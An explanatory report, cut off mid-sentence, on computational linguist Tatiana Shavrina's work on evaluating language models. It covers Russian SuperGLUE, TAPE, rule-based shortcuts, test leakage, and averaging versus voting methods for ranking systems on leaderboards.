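# Tatiana Shavrina on evaluating language models and on AI ethics

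## Shavrina's career and the basics of language-model testing

Tatiana Shavrina is a Russian computational linguist who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on ways to test them. She led the teams that built the text generators ruGPT-3 and mGPT and the Russian-language benchmark Russian SuperGLUE. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems under equal conditions. By March 2026 she was working at Meta. This report describes and assesses three positions she has taken in papers, lectures and a Russian-language Telegram channel: that researchers should measure machine ability with broad tests of language, that published scores often mislead, and that safe AI needs open data and open models.

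### From text collections to language models

On her website, Shavrina describes herself as "a fascinated linguist who has moved to data science" and promises to write about programming errors that would be "obvious to linguists (if they would read the code)". Her timeline there begins in 2011 at the Russian National Corpus. A corpus is a large body of text collected for study, and linguists search this one to see how words and constructions are used in real Russian. In 2013 she moved to the General Internet-Corpus of Russian, which covers the language of the web, as a linguist and project coordinator. For most of these years she was also studying, first theoretical and applied linguistics at Moscow State University and then, from 2016, computational linguistics at the Higher School of Economics, where she was a doctoral student until 2021.

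Her next two corpora were meant for machines rather than human readers. She built Taiga (2017) alone, as an open collection of Russian text for machine learning. Omnia Russica followed in 2018 and combined all the sources then available into a corpus of 33 billion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 250 years.

After a year as a data scientist at 1C, a Russian maker of business software, she joined the bank Sber in 2018 as a research lead. There she moved from collecting text to building and testing the systems that use it. In 2019 her team's language model passed the final school examination in Russian, performing by her account at the level of an average pupil. Russian SuperGLUE followed in 2020, ruGPT-3 and the image generator ruDALL-E in 2021, and mGPT in 2022. From 2021 she also directed research projects at AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research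 Institute in Moscow. Underline's *Tatiana Shavrina*, a speaker's biography from her time at Sber, lists her as leader of the "AGI NLP" team, short for artificial general intelligence and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

In November 2023 she became a principal machine learning engineer at Snap, Snapchat's maker, and led work on the language model for its My AI chatbot, according to *Tatiana Shavrina*, her entry in The Org's directory of company staff. She later moved to Meta. In 2025 she co-authored MLGym, a test environment for AI research agents, in a group of seventeen that included Meta researchers (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). By March 2026 she was at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. Her biography for a London seminar that month, UCL ELLIS's *Advancing Scientific Research with AI Research Agents* (2026), gives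 her team's subject as "AI Agents Accelerating AI Research itself". *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month, also lists her at FAIR and names her as one of its two contact authors.

### How developers train a language model

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. Tikhomirov (2025) illustrates this with two examples in a Russian lecture, *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)* ("Large language models"). When filling the gap in "The first person in space was ___", a good model of Russian gives most of the probability to "Gagarin". It also gives "I ate a fried steak" a higher probability than "I ate a fried nail".

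Training a model to do this requires no human-written answers, because the text already contains them. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If "Gagarin" had a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5; if it had 0.05, the penalty is about 3. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats the process for billions of tokens.

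The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given what came before". GPT-style models such as ruGPT-3 work this way, from left to right. BERT, the older type of model that Shavrina's team used for the school examination, learns by filling gaps in the middle of sentences, using the words on both sides.

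At this stage the model can only continue text. Gubanov (2026) stresses in *Большие языковые модели*, another Russian lecture, that a language model initially only predicts the next token. He writes the process as X → XY, where X is the prompt and Y the continuation. A user who types in an examination question may therefore get another question back, since such questions often appear in lists on the web. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task or behaviour. They might use questions followed by answers to train a model to answer questions, or a few thousand correctly labelled film reviews to train it to sort reviews into good and bad. The arithmetic is much the same as in the earlier training, but the amount of text is far smaller.

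Both stages make the model depend on the text its developers include, so the contents of the corpus affect testing. If the corpus contains a web page with an exam and its answer key, training will raise the probability of exactly those answers, and a good mark on that exam will be weak evidence of the model's command of Russian. Researchers call the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data test leakage, or contamination. Whoever assembled the corpus can search it for the exam, and so can anyone else if the corpus is open, as Taiga is. Outsiders have to infer the contents of a closed corpus from the model's behaviour.

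The maker of Omnia Russica can name its sources, however, but can't have read all its sentences, so finding leaked test questions requires automatic search. The simplest method checks whether a run of, say, ten words from a test question also appears in the corpus. This finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations. Open data therefore makes it possible to check for leakage, but the check is incomplete, which affects how strong her later argument for openness is.

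### How a benchmark works

In an invented example, a team wants to know how well AI systems handle short Russian texts. It writes 1,000 paragraphs, each with a yes-or-no question, and records the right answers. In one paragraph, Anna misses the night train and takes the morning bus, and the question is whether she travelled by train.

The team then splits the questions into three sets. Developers receive 700 questions with answers as a training set, on which they may fine-tune their systems, and another 100 with answers as a validation set, for comparing versions of a system and choosing one. The remaining 200 are the test set, for which developers see at most the questions. They submit their system's answers, and the organisers mark these against a private answer key and post the score on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems.

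Developers need a separate validation set to choose between versions of a model. A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the best has partly picked the luckiest, so its validation score will overstate its ability. Only questions used neither in training nor in choosing the version give a fair estimate, which is why the organisers hide the answers to the last 200 questions.

The metric is the rule that turns replies into a number. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 120 of the 200 test questions and "no" for the other 80. A system answers 100 of the "yes" questions and 50 of the "no" questions correctly. Its accuracy, the share of correct replies, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. That is only 15 percentage points higher than the 60% scored by a program that always replies "yes" without looking at the paragraph.

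Some benchmarks therefore use a stricter metric, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect replies and 0 for the program that always replies "yes" (by convention, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero). Our system has 100 correct and 30 wrong "yes" replies, and 50 correct and 20 wrong "no" replies, so its coefficient is

(100 × 50 − 30 × 20) / √(130 × 120 × 80 × 70) ≈ 0.47

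The same replies score 75% on one metric and slightly less than halfway between random guessing and a perfect score on the other.

Most benchmarks have several tasks. Suppose the team adds a second one, in which the system picks the more sensible of two endings to a story, and our system scores 65% on it. The overall score is usually the plain average of the task scores, here 70%. To interpret that number, the team needs a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. A group of Russian speakers answers the questions under the same conditions and scores 95% and 99%, an average of 97%, so the system is well short of people. But the average doesn't show whether the system is fair at both tasks or excellent at one and very bad at the other. Scores of 95% and 45% would also average 70%, and 45% on a choice between two endings is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

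Newer tests often omit the training set. In few-shot evaluation, the tester puts a few solved examples into the model's input before the new question and does no further training. This takes fewer resources and suits models that people use for many purposes. It doesn't prevent leakage, since the test questions may already have been in the text the model was trained on.

Yes-or-no questions are also the easiest to score. *Evaluation and Benchmarking*, a university lecture (Minneker, 2026), starts with the example of a program that summarises news articles and a product manager who wants to know whether it is ready to ship. This task has no answer key, because two good summaries of the same article may have hardly a sentence in common. The tester has to measure overlap with a reference answer, or use human judges or another language model to judge the summaries, and each method introduces its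 own errors.

The meaning of a score also depends on which people set the human baseline. Shavrina's examination project used an average pupil. Her London seminar in March 2026 covered AIRS-Bench, which uses the best result human researchers had reached on each task. In this benchmark, AI agents carry out research from the first idea through experiments to refinement, without any starter code. According to UCL ELLIS, agents beat the best human result on four tasks and fell short on sixteen, and even the best agents stayed below the theoretical maximum. A system may outperform an average pupil years before it outperforms a specialist, so a claim of "human level" performance means little unless it specifies which humans were used for comparison.

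Researchers at FAIR also use benchmark scores to guide how programs improve themselves, not only to rank finished systems. Zhang and colleagues study programs they call hyperagents, each made up of a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites the code of both. The experiment starts with one simple hyperagent and keeps every working descendant in an archive. Each round picks parents from the archive, with better odds for those that scored well and have fewer working offspring. The parents produce altered versions of themselves, which are then tested. On a coding benchmark, the gains matched those of an earlier self-improving system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they were clearly larger in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. What a hyperagent had learned about improving itself in those two fields also helped it in a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics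 problems.

Zhang and colleagues note that the underlying language models stayed frozen, that the evaluation rules were fixed, and that the results don't establish self-improvement that speeds up or has no limit. Still, a score matters more when it decides which programs the search builds on than when it is only reported in a table, because if the test rewards the wrong thing, the search will select for it.

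### The Telegram channel and the talks

Shavrina has explained this material to Russian speakers for years. Her Telegram channel, "Kali Novskaya", covers research on language processing. In a post about a paper accepted at EACL 2023, a computational linguistics conference, she told readers that she would write more often about work with her colleagues and draw attention to scientific problems that get less hype than ChatGPT. She started a regular series for such posts, #nlp_papers. The first paper in the series, *Vote'n'Rank*, deals with the averaging problem from the example above. She wrote that testing a modern model produces 20 or 30 metrics, some running from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, and that these clearly cannot be averaged. The post summarizes the paper in a few paragraphs of Russian, links to the article and the code, and invites readers to use the method in their own tests.

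She has also involved other developers in testing through contests. According to her Sber biography on Underline, she had by then organised five evaluation tracks for Russian, competitions in which many teams attempt the same task under the same rules. One was the 2019 contest at AI Journey, Sber's AI conference, where entrants had to get neural networks to pass the state school examination.

Shavrina's *LLM Evaluation*, a set of 80 slides in English, is a full course on the subject. The first item on its agenda is what people expect of language models, "modeling language or modeling intelligence". The slides run from the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots and vote for the better one. They also cover metrics for each stage of training, safety tests, leaked test data and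 the dispute over whether large models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for.

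## Measuring machine ability with language tests

Shavrina explained the reasoning behind her benchmarks in a 2021 article in *Voprosy Jazykoznanija*, a Russian journal of linguistics. She argues that people can put any intellectual task into words, so researchers can use text to test every kind of thinking and give people and machines the same questions. But a developer with enough data can beat any single test. A claim about a machine's ability therefore needs many tests of different kinds and a human baseline.

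Shavrina gives the example of a system that passed the Russian school-leaving examination but, in her view, imitates success without knowing Russian. An examiner can infer a good deal from a pupil's mark, because a teenager who can punctuate a difficult sentence can nearly always follow a story or explain a joke too. The same inference fails for a program, because the examination repeats its question types from year to year. A developer can train a program on past papers, one question type at a time, until it passes but can do nothing else.

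*Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* (Fenogenova, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2022), which Shavrina co-wrote, supports the premise about words. It points out that text tests allow comparisons with people even on skills that neuroscience has not clearly defined, such as common sense and goal-setting. Still, putting a task into words can change it. Answering a written question about whether a sofa will fit through a door takes different skills from judging it by eye.

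The premise about data is a bigger problem for her, since a developer who can beat one test with enough data may be able to beat nine. Adding tests makes this harder, but gives real protection only if a shortcut that works on one test fails on the others.

### Nine tasks for Russian

Russian SuperGLUE put the argument into practice. Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020), in *RussianSuperGLUE*, modelled it on SuperGLUE, an English benchmark, at a time when most such tests were in English. Its nine tasks fall into five groups:

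- **Textual entailment**, or whether one text follows from another. TERRa has two possible answers and RCB has three (it follows, it contradicts, neither). LiDiRus is a diagnostic set of 1,104 sentence pairs translated from English, with labels for 33 features of language and knowledge.
- **Common sense.** In RUSSE the system decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In PARus it picks the likelier cause or effect of an event.
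- **World knowledge.** DaNetQA consists of yes-or-no questions, each with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- **Machine reading.** MuSeRC questions require information from several sentences. In RuCoS the system fills in a missing name in a sentence about a news story.
- **Reasoning.** In RWSD the system works out which noun a pronoun refers to.

One RWSD item reads, in English, "The cup doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too big." The system answers true or false to the claim that "it" refers to the cup. Both nouns are masculine in Russian, so grammatical gender doesn't show which one is meant. If "big" becomes "small", the pronoun refers to the suitcase instead. A reader gets this right by knowing how objects fit into containers.

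One PARus item tests knowledge of social customs. The system is told that guests at a party were hiding behind the sofa, and it must choose whether the reason was that it was a surprise party or a birthday party. Both could be true, but only a surprise party explains the hiding.

The human baseline came from crowd workers on Toloka, an online platform for small paid jobs. After a short training phase, three to five workers answered each question, and the majority vote became the human answer. The organisers mixed in control questions and threw out the work of anyone who did badly on them. "Human level" here therefore means the majority vote of a few attentive non-experts. On MuSeRC, where a question can have several right answers, they marked every option correctly only 42% of the time.

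Shavrina and colleagues also used the diagnostic set to compare languages. They trained a multilingual model, MultiBERT, on entailment and tested it on the English and Russian versions of the same sentence pairs. The Matthews correlation was 0.20 in English and 0.15 in Russian. The model did better in English on sentence structure, such as omitted words and prepositional phrases, and better in Russian on several logical and semantic categories. A model's English score is therefore a poor guide to its ability in Russian. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the categories were designed with English in mind and a translated test can miss features peculiar to Russian.

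### Repairs in version 1.1

In the first results, people averaged 0.802 over the nine tasks and the best model, RuBERT, averaged 0.546, yet on the RUSSE task RuBERT scored 0.894 and people 0.747. Another model, mBART, later reached almost 99% on RUSSE. The organisers had converted RUSSE from a public dataset, and Fenogenova and colleagues suspected that the answers had leaked. They wrote a new test set of 18,892 examples, using sentences from 2020 news sites. On this set, people scored 80.5% and the best model 72.9%.

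DaNetQA had a different fault. About 80% of the right answers were "yes", so a program that always said yes would have scored about the same. The two models in the 2020 paper did no better, at 75% and 79%. Version 1.1 has a larger test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, and the best single model scored 65.7% on it. The team also doubled the RuCoS test data, added training examples to MuSeRC and corrected typing errors in both.

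On the new version's leaderboard in early 2021, people scored 0.811 and the best system, Golden Transformer, scored 0.679. The best single model, RuGPT3XL, scored 0.535 with few-shot evaluation. Golden Transformer was an ensemble, and Fenogenova and colleagues attribute its lead to "simplistic" hackathon methods: combining models, translating automatically and training another program to weight the results. Golden Transformer outscored people on MuSeRC but scored 0 on LiDiRus, which is no better than guessing. On the pronoun task it did worse than a program that always answers "false".

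### Simple rules on the same tests

Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, tested how well a program could do on version 1.1 without machine learning. They searched the training data by hand for regularities and used them to write short lists of if-then rules. When no rule applied, the program gave the most common answer or chose at random.

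The rules are crude. One rule for TERRa is that the second text follows from the first if the first has more than 32 words, which was right for 60% of the validation examples it covered. Another is that the second text doesn't follow if it contains "only" or "man", which was right for 66% of the examples it covered. In MuSeRC, the rule that an answer is wrong if it has no word in common with the passage was right for 89%. In DaNetQA, every validation question that began with the Russian for "does it belong to" had the answer "no".

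The table gives the scores that Iazykova and colleagues collected in May 2021. They are accuracy scores, except for LiDiRus (Matthews correlation) and for MuSeRC and RuCoS (F1, which balances missed answers against false alarms). The "best system" differs from row to row, but the bottom row gives the best overall score of any single system.

| Task | People | Best system | Most common answer | Rules |
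|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERRa | 0.920 | 0.871 | 0.513 | 0.549 |
| RCB | 0.702 | 0.546 | 0.484 | 0.438 |
| LiDiRus | 0.626 | 0.231 | 0.000 | 0.147 |
| RUSSE | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.587 | 0.595 |
| PARus | 0.982 | 0.908 | 0.498 | 0.478 |
| DaNetQA | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.642 |
| MuSeRC | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.000 | 0.671 |
| RuCoS | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| RWSD | 0.840 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
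| Overall | 0.811 | 0.679 | 0.374 | 0.468 |

Overall, the rules matched RuGPT3Medium, beat RuGPT3Small (0.438) and came close to Multilingual BERT (0.495). Iazykova and colleagues conclude that much of the models' performance probably comes from shortcuts of this kind, not from understanding Russian. They concede that they have no direct proof. Two programs can get the same score in different ways, and the researchers left for later the obvious check of whether the models and the rules get the same questions right.

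The pronoun task is the most damaging case. A system can match the top score without any rules by always answering "false", which is right for 103 of the 154 test questions (66.9%). Six models of quite different designs scored exactly 0.669, and no system did better. The six probably answered "false" every time, since they are unlikely to have all reached the same total by reasoning. The 2021 scores did not measure common sense, though questions like the one about the cup and the suitcase may be a good test of it.

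On PARus, though, the rules did no better than a coin toss, while the best system reached 0.908, and on RuCoS the gap was even wider. The critics accept that the large models seem to have learned something about Russian on these two tasks and MuSeRC. Their objection therefore applies more to the middle and bottom of the leaderboard than to the top.

The results also expose a weakness in the argument for using many tests, which is that one trick can work on most of them. Rules based on text length helped on six of the nine tasks, as did rules based on shared words. The tasks are supposed to test different skills, but they were built in similar ways, often by crowd workers who wanted to finish quickly, and ended up with similar flaws. Version 1.1 did not fix this. It balanced the answers in DaNetQA, but the rules still scored 64.2% there, just short of the best single model, and it left the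 pronoun task unchanged. Iazykova and colleagues asked the organisers to rebalance the test sets, diversify the questions and publish the scores of trivial programs. The leaderboard printed by Fenogenova and colleagues does include the rules, with a score of 0.468.

### Fewer examples and damaged text

TAPE, short for Text Attack and Perturbation Evaluation, removes one source of shortcuts, the large training set. Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues (2022), in *TAPE*, wanted harder tasks because systems had matched people on most existing Russian question-answering sets. They made six datasets:

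- Winograd, on ambiguous references such as "a brooch from Pompeii that has survived the centuries" (the brooch or the city?).
- RuOpenBookQA and RuWorldTree, multiple-choice questions in elementary science.
- MultiQ, with questions that take two steps. To find the source of the river that the Getar flows into, the system has to learn from one text that this river is the Hrazdan, and from another that the Hrazdan begins at Lake Sevan.
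- CheGeKa, quiz questions with free answers.
- Ethics, on moral judgments about short texts.

The few-shot tests give a model zero, one, four or eight solved examples. Because the choice of examples can strongly affect the result, the testers draw them at random five times and report the spread. On one ethics task the standard deviation reached 16 points, so a single run would have been unreliable.

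For most tasks the model doesn't write an answer. The tester puts each candidate answer into a template and calculates the perplexity of the resulting text,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where n is the number of tokens. This is the average training penalty from the previous section, put through an exponential. The candidate with the lowest perplexity, the text that the model finds least surprising, counts as its choice. On MultiQ and CheGeKa the model has to generate the answer itself.

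The tests used three ruGPT-3 models with 125 to 760 million parameters. Averaged over all tasks, people got 76% right and the largest model got 36% with no examples and 37% with eight. On the two tasks with free answers, the models scored close to zero, and a manual check of 100 outputs per task confirmed that few were correct, however they were worded. On Winograd without examples, the models answered "no" about 97% of the time. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results show the gap as it was in 2022. People also had an advantage, according to the paper, because they trained on worked examples with explanations before they started.

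The second half of the design tests models on damaged text. A program swaps letters for their neighbours on the keyboard, replaces words with emoji, deletes or reorders words, translates the question into English and back, or adds distracting text. Filters discard versions that stray too far from the original meaning, and names in the quiz questions stay intact. The test measures the share of correct answers that change after the damage.

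On the science questions, typos made the models get wrong 50% to 62% of the questions they had answered correctly, while translating the text into another language and back did so for 19% to 25%. A person would barely notice most of the typos. Showing the models more examples made them more sensitive to typos, though less easily misled by distractors. These figures need some caution because the models got only about 35% to 40% of the four-option questions right before the text was changed. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which almost any change to the text will upset.

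### How TAPE's ethics labels came about

The ethics datasets were the first of their kind in Russian, and their labels record crowd workers' opinions. The team began with a list of keywords such as "kill", "give" and "create", added synonyms, and pulled short passages containing these words from the news and fiction in Shavrina's Taiga corpus. Workers on Toloka then answered five yes-or-no questions about each passage, one each on virtue, law, morality, justice and utilitarianism.

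In the first of two versions, the workers say only whether the passage touches on a concept, such as good or cruel intentions, or gains and losses. In the second, they judge whether the characters meant well, kept to the laws of their time, did what society approves of, got what they deserved, and ended up better off without making others much unhappier. One passage is about a 100-year-old woman who gave home-made biscuits to a small child for helping her across a busy road. In the first version, it touches on virtue, justice and utilitarianism but not law or morality. In the second, all five answers are "yes".

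Each passage got three to five votes, and the majority decided. For the first version, the workers were 481 Russian speakers in 16 countries, most of them under 50. Taktasheva and colleagues report agreement scores above 90 in a trial run, using a statistical method that estimates how reliable each worker is. In the same trial, three workers gave the same answer only 36% to 63% of the time, depending on the concept. Elsewhere in the paper, Taktasheva and colleagues call the agreement "moderate". They also warn that norms in Russian-speaking societies are changing fast and recommend repeating the labelling from year to year.

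The scores are therefore hard to interpret. On the first version, the largest model had an accuracy of 68.6% without examples, against 52.9% for people. The model had answered "no" to almost everything, which is the right label 68.6% of the time across the five questions, and its F1 score was 0.3 out of 100. Its higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of better moral judgment. The human figure means that a second group of people disagreed with the first group's labels almost half the time. A high score on this test would show that a model can predict what a majority of these workers said, but not whether it would behave well.

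### From answer keys to written criteria

Both benchmarks soon became inadequate for testing chatbots. Russian SuperGLUE was made for systems that developers fine-tune separately for each task, whereas people use a chatbot by telling it what to do. *MERA* (2024), a Russian benchmark designed for this kind of use, cites the rapid development of large language models as the reason for a new test. Its 21 tasks are all written as instructions and cover 10 skills. They span a wider range than the older sets, from language understanding to expert knowledge, programming and ethical biases. Shared code keeps the test conditions the same for every model. The first version had no tasks that require a model to write a longer text, and the paper listed these as future work.

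Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, filled that gap with POLLUX. It has 2,100 prompts written by hand, in 35 types that include creative writing, programming and everyday requests to an assistant. Each type has a list of detailed criteria instead of an answer key. Other language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, score every reply against the list and explain the scores. The usual alternative is to have people compare replies side by side, which is expensive and yields a preference without an explanation. Shavrina is not an author of the paper, but one of its authors is Alena Fenogenova, who worked with her on Russian SuperGLUE and TAPE.

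POLLUX keeps Shavrina's principle of using many varied tasks, and the rules about word counts would be of little help on it. But its scores are now only as reliable as the model that assigns them. A system that has learned what kind of answers that model rates highly could score well for much the same reason that the exam system did well on school exams.

### Research tasks for AI agents

MLGym, the 2025 test environment that Shavrina co-authored, gives AI agents research projects instead of questions. An agent starts with a working but unremarkable solution to a task, the baseline, and tries to improve on it by writing code and running experiments. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a study that trains such agents, lists the 13 tasks. They include predicting house prices, classifying and captioning images, training a small language model, steering through a maze, solving logic puzzles and finding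 strategies for games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Another is textual entailment, the same problem as in TERRa, but in MLGym the agent has to build a system that solves it.

Each task has its own measure, and on some a lower score is better, so averaging the scores would make no sense. One result is whether the agent beat the baseline, and the other is the area under its performance profile. This curve shows the share of tasks on which the agent came within a given factor of the best result by any agent. If an agent comes within 10% of the best result on eight of the 13 tasks, its curve is at 8/13 at that point. A larger area means better performance across the tasks as a whole.

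Nathani and colleagues found that the leading models of early 2025 could usually beat the baselines, mostly by finding better settings for an existing method, such as how fast a model learns. The models did not come up with new hypotheses, algorithms or model designs. Beating a baseline is therefore a lenient standard, because an agent can do it by tuning settings, which is useful but not what most people mean by research.

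## Why benchmark scores can mislead

Most leaderboards, unlike MLGym, average scores that have no common scale. Shavrina has argued since 2021 that the resulting rankings are unreliable, including those that place language models above people. In her lectures, she adds that test leakage can make even the score on a single task misleading.

### Three kinds of average

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated four leaderboards as they stood in May 2021. The two that changed were GLUE, a set of English language tasks, and SuperGLUE, its harder successor and the template for Russian SuperGLUE. Both rank systems by the arithmetic mean of their task scores. Shavrina and Malykh compared this with two other means, where x₁ to xₙ are the scores on n tasks:

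- Arithmetic mean: (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean: n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

If one system scores 90 on each of two tasks and another scores 99 and 81, both have an arithmetic mean of 90. But the uneven system's geometric mean is √(99 × 81), or 89.5, and its harmonic mean is 89.1, so it ranks second on either measure. With these two means, a strong result on one task makes up for less of a weak result on another.

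Shavrina and Malykh criticize the arithmetic mean for ignoring how widely a system's scores vary. It also gives the same weight to a SuperGLUE task with 146 test questions as to one with 10,000, and to data from 2005 as to data from 2019, although tasks differ in how easily they leak. And it mixes different metrics, such as accuracy and the Matthews correlation. They borrow their remedy from computer performance measurement, where the usual advice is to use the harmonic mean for rates and the geometric mean for results expressed relative to a reference machine.

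The other two means do depend on how much scores vary, but neither accounts for a test's size, age or leakage. The argument from rates is also doubtful. A driver who covers 60 km at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h averages 40 km/h, the harmonic mean, because the whole trip takes three hours. Accuracy scores on two tests have no equivalent of the hours to add up. Choosing the harmonic mean therefore reflects a preference for all-round systems, which fits Shavrina's case for broad testing but doesn't correct a mathematical mistake.

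Both alternatives also fail when a score is 0. A single 0 makes the geometric mean 0, however good the other scores are, and the Matthews correlation can even be negative. Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge this problem, which would have affected Russian SuperGLUE, where Golden Transformer scored 0 on the diagnostic set.

### People back in first place

With the new means, the human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE, overtaking DeBERTa, which had led both leaderboards. The order did not change on XTREME and XGLUE, two multilingual benchmarks where the gaps between systems were larger. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that no model had yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

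The scores printed in their tables are enough to check this. The table below is recomputed from those scores. Each cell gives the human result first, then DeBERTa's.

| Scores counted | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, eight tasks | 89.8 / 90.3 | 89.1 / 89.9 | 88.3 / 89.5 |
| SuperGLUE, eight tasks and two diagnostic sets | 89.4 / 88.3 | 88.7 / 87.6 | 88.0 / 86.9 |
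| GLUE, ten scores | 87.6 / 90.9 | 86.9 / 90.5 | 86.2 / 90.1 |
| GLUE, ten scores and the diagnostic set | 86.6 / 87.4 | 85.9 / 86.2 | 85.2 / 84.8 |

On SuperGLUE, the choice between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means does not change who ranks first. DeBERTa leads by all three over the eight tasks, and humans lead by all three when the two diagnostic sets are included. The paper compares an arithmetic mean over the eight tasks with geometric and harmonic means over all ten columns, which makes the effect of the extra columns look like an effect of the formula. Its own statistics give humans a higher total score over the ten columns, 894.40 against 882.55 for DeBERTa, so humans also have the higher arithmetic mean over those columns.

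The GLUE comparison is also uneven because DeBERTa's mean includes the diagnostic set, for which the table has no human score. DeBERTa scored 53.2 on that set, its worst result by 18 points. People therefore average 86.9 over ten scores and DeBERTa 86.2 over eleven. Without the diagnostic set, DeBERTa leads comfortably. A second table, in the appendix, includes a human diagnostic score of 76.6. With that score added, DeBERTa is still narrowly ahead by the geometric mean, and it scores 1.004 times the human level in that table. Only the harmonic mean then favours people, by less than half a point.

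The reversal thus comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Counting the diagnostic sets is defensible because they reveal weaknesses that the main tasks miss, but the same argument would apply to an arithmetic mean. The human score on these sets is also uncertain. Six language researchers produced GLUE's diagnostic baseline by labelling 50 sentence pairs, and the same 76.6 appears in the SuperGLUE table.

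### Tasks as voters

A year later, Shavrina and seven co-authors replaced averaging with voting in *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022). *Vote'n'Rank* treats each task as a voter and each system as a candidate. It ranks the systems from best to worst on each task, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. Because only the order matters, nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy equal a point of correlation.

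Their toy example has four systems and five tasks:

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | B | C | D |
| 2nd | B | C | D | B | B |
| 3rd | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4th | D | B | A | A | A |

Under the plurality rule, which counts first places, A wins with two. The Borda rule gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and B wins with 9 points to 8 for C, 7 for D and 6 for A. Under the threshold rule, the system with the fewest last places wins, which is C, with none. B is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each rival on a majority of tasks. The other four rules are variations on these. Dowdall, for instance, gives 1 point for a first place, ½ for a second and ⅓ for a third, and leaves A and B tied.

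The right rule depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants the best tool for at least a few jobs might choose A, and someone who needs to avoid a bad failure might choose C. Rofin and colleagues also ranked seven small models on a combination of accuracy, computing power used and social bias. DeBERTa was the most accurate, but the top model under a weighted Borda count was DistilBERT, a compressed model that needs less computing power.

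When they applied the rules to the real leaderboards, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places on GLUE, to second. On SuperGLUE, it won under three rules (plurality, Dowdall and Copeland, which counts wins and losses in pairwise comparisons) and tied for first under a fourth. The Borda rule gave the same winner as the arithmetic mean. With all tasks weighted equally, SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner, meaning a system that beats every other in pairwise comparisons.

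Pairwise rules also handle missing scores better than Shavrina's earlier method did. VALUE, a benchmark for understanding video, has human results on only six of its 11 tasks. The Copeland, minimax and Condorcet rules compare people with each system on those six alone, so a missing score on a hard task can't give anyone an advantage, the way one did on GLUE. People rank first under all three rules.

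The voting rules also have drawbacks. Plurality and minimax left 17 of the 22 SuperGLUE entries tied. Under other rules, adding a system can change the order of two others whose scores stay the same. When Rofin and colleagues added systems to the SuperGLUE leaderboard one at a time in random order, this happened about five times per run with Borda and about once with Copeland, but never with the arithmetic mean. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), on benchmarks for optimisation algorithms, cites a theorem from voting theory showing that no method based only on relative ranks can be perfect. It recommends using raw scores instead, because ranking counts every gap between neighbours as one place, whether the gap is a tenth of a point or twenty points. Voting also doesn't determine which tasks to include, and that choice decided the SuperGLUE result.

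### Emergent abilities and leaked tests

If scores are inflated, combining them differently doesn't help. In her evaluation slides, from about 2024, Shavrina raises this problem with emergent abilities, which are skills that language models seem to acquire without training for them. She concludes that these "cannot be stated reliably", since "everybody is training on tests (un)knowingly".

Her slides list several definitions from the literature. An emergent ability may be one that nobody trained the model for, one that the model picked up from its general training text, or one that large models have and small models lack. Some researchers add that it must appear suddenly and at an unpredictable model size. Leakage is the biggest problem for the first definition, because if the training text contained the test, the developers did train the model for it, though by accident. It isn't a problem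 for the second, because a leaked answer also comes from the training text.

Shavrina also gives the opposing case. By then researchers had declared 137 emergent abilities, from playing chess to knowing Swahili proverbs, and she notes that memorised examples can't explain some of them, such as reasoning and checking facts. She counters with leaks that developers had reported themselves: HellaSwag and MMLU for Llama 2, HumanEval and DROP for GPT-4, and LAMBADA and HellaSwag for Gemini. These admissions are good evidence that leakage is common. She also relies on three studies, but she overstates their findings.

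**Question order.** A public dataset has a fixed order that usually means nothing, so a model that has never seen it should not find that order more probable than a shuffled one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, cut a dataset into 50 pieces and calculated for each piece

s = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders)

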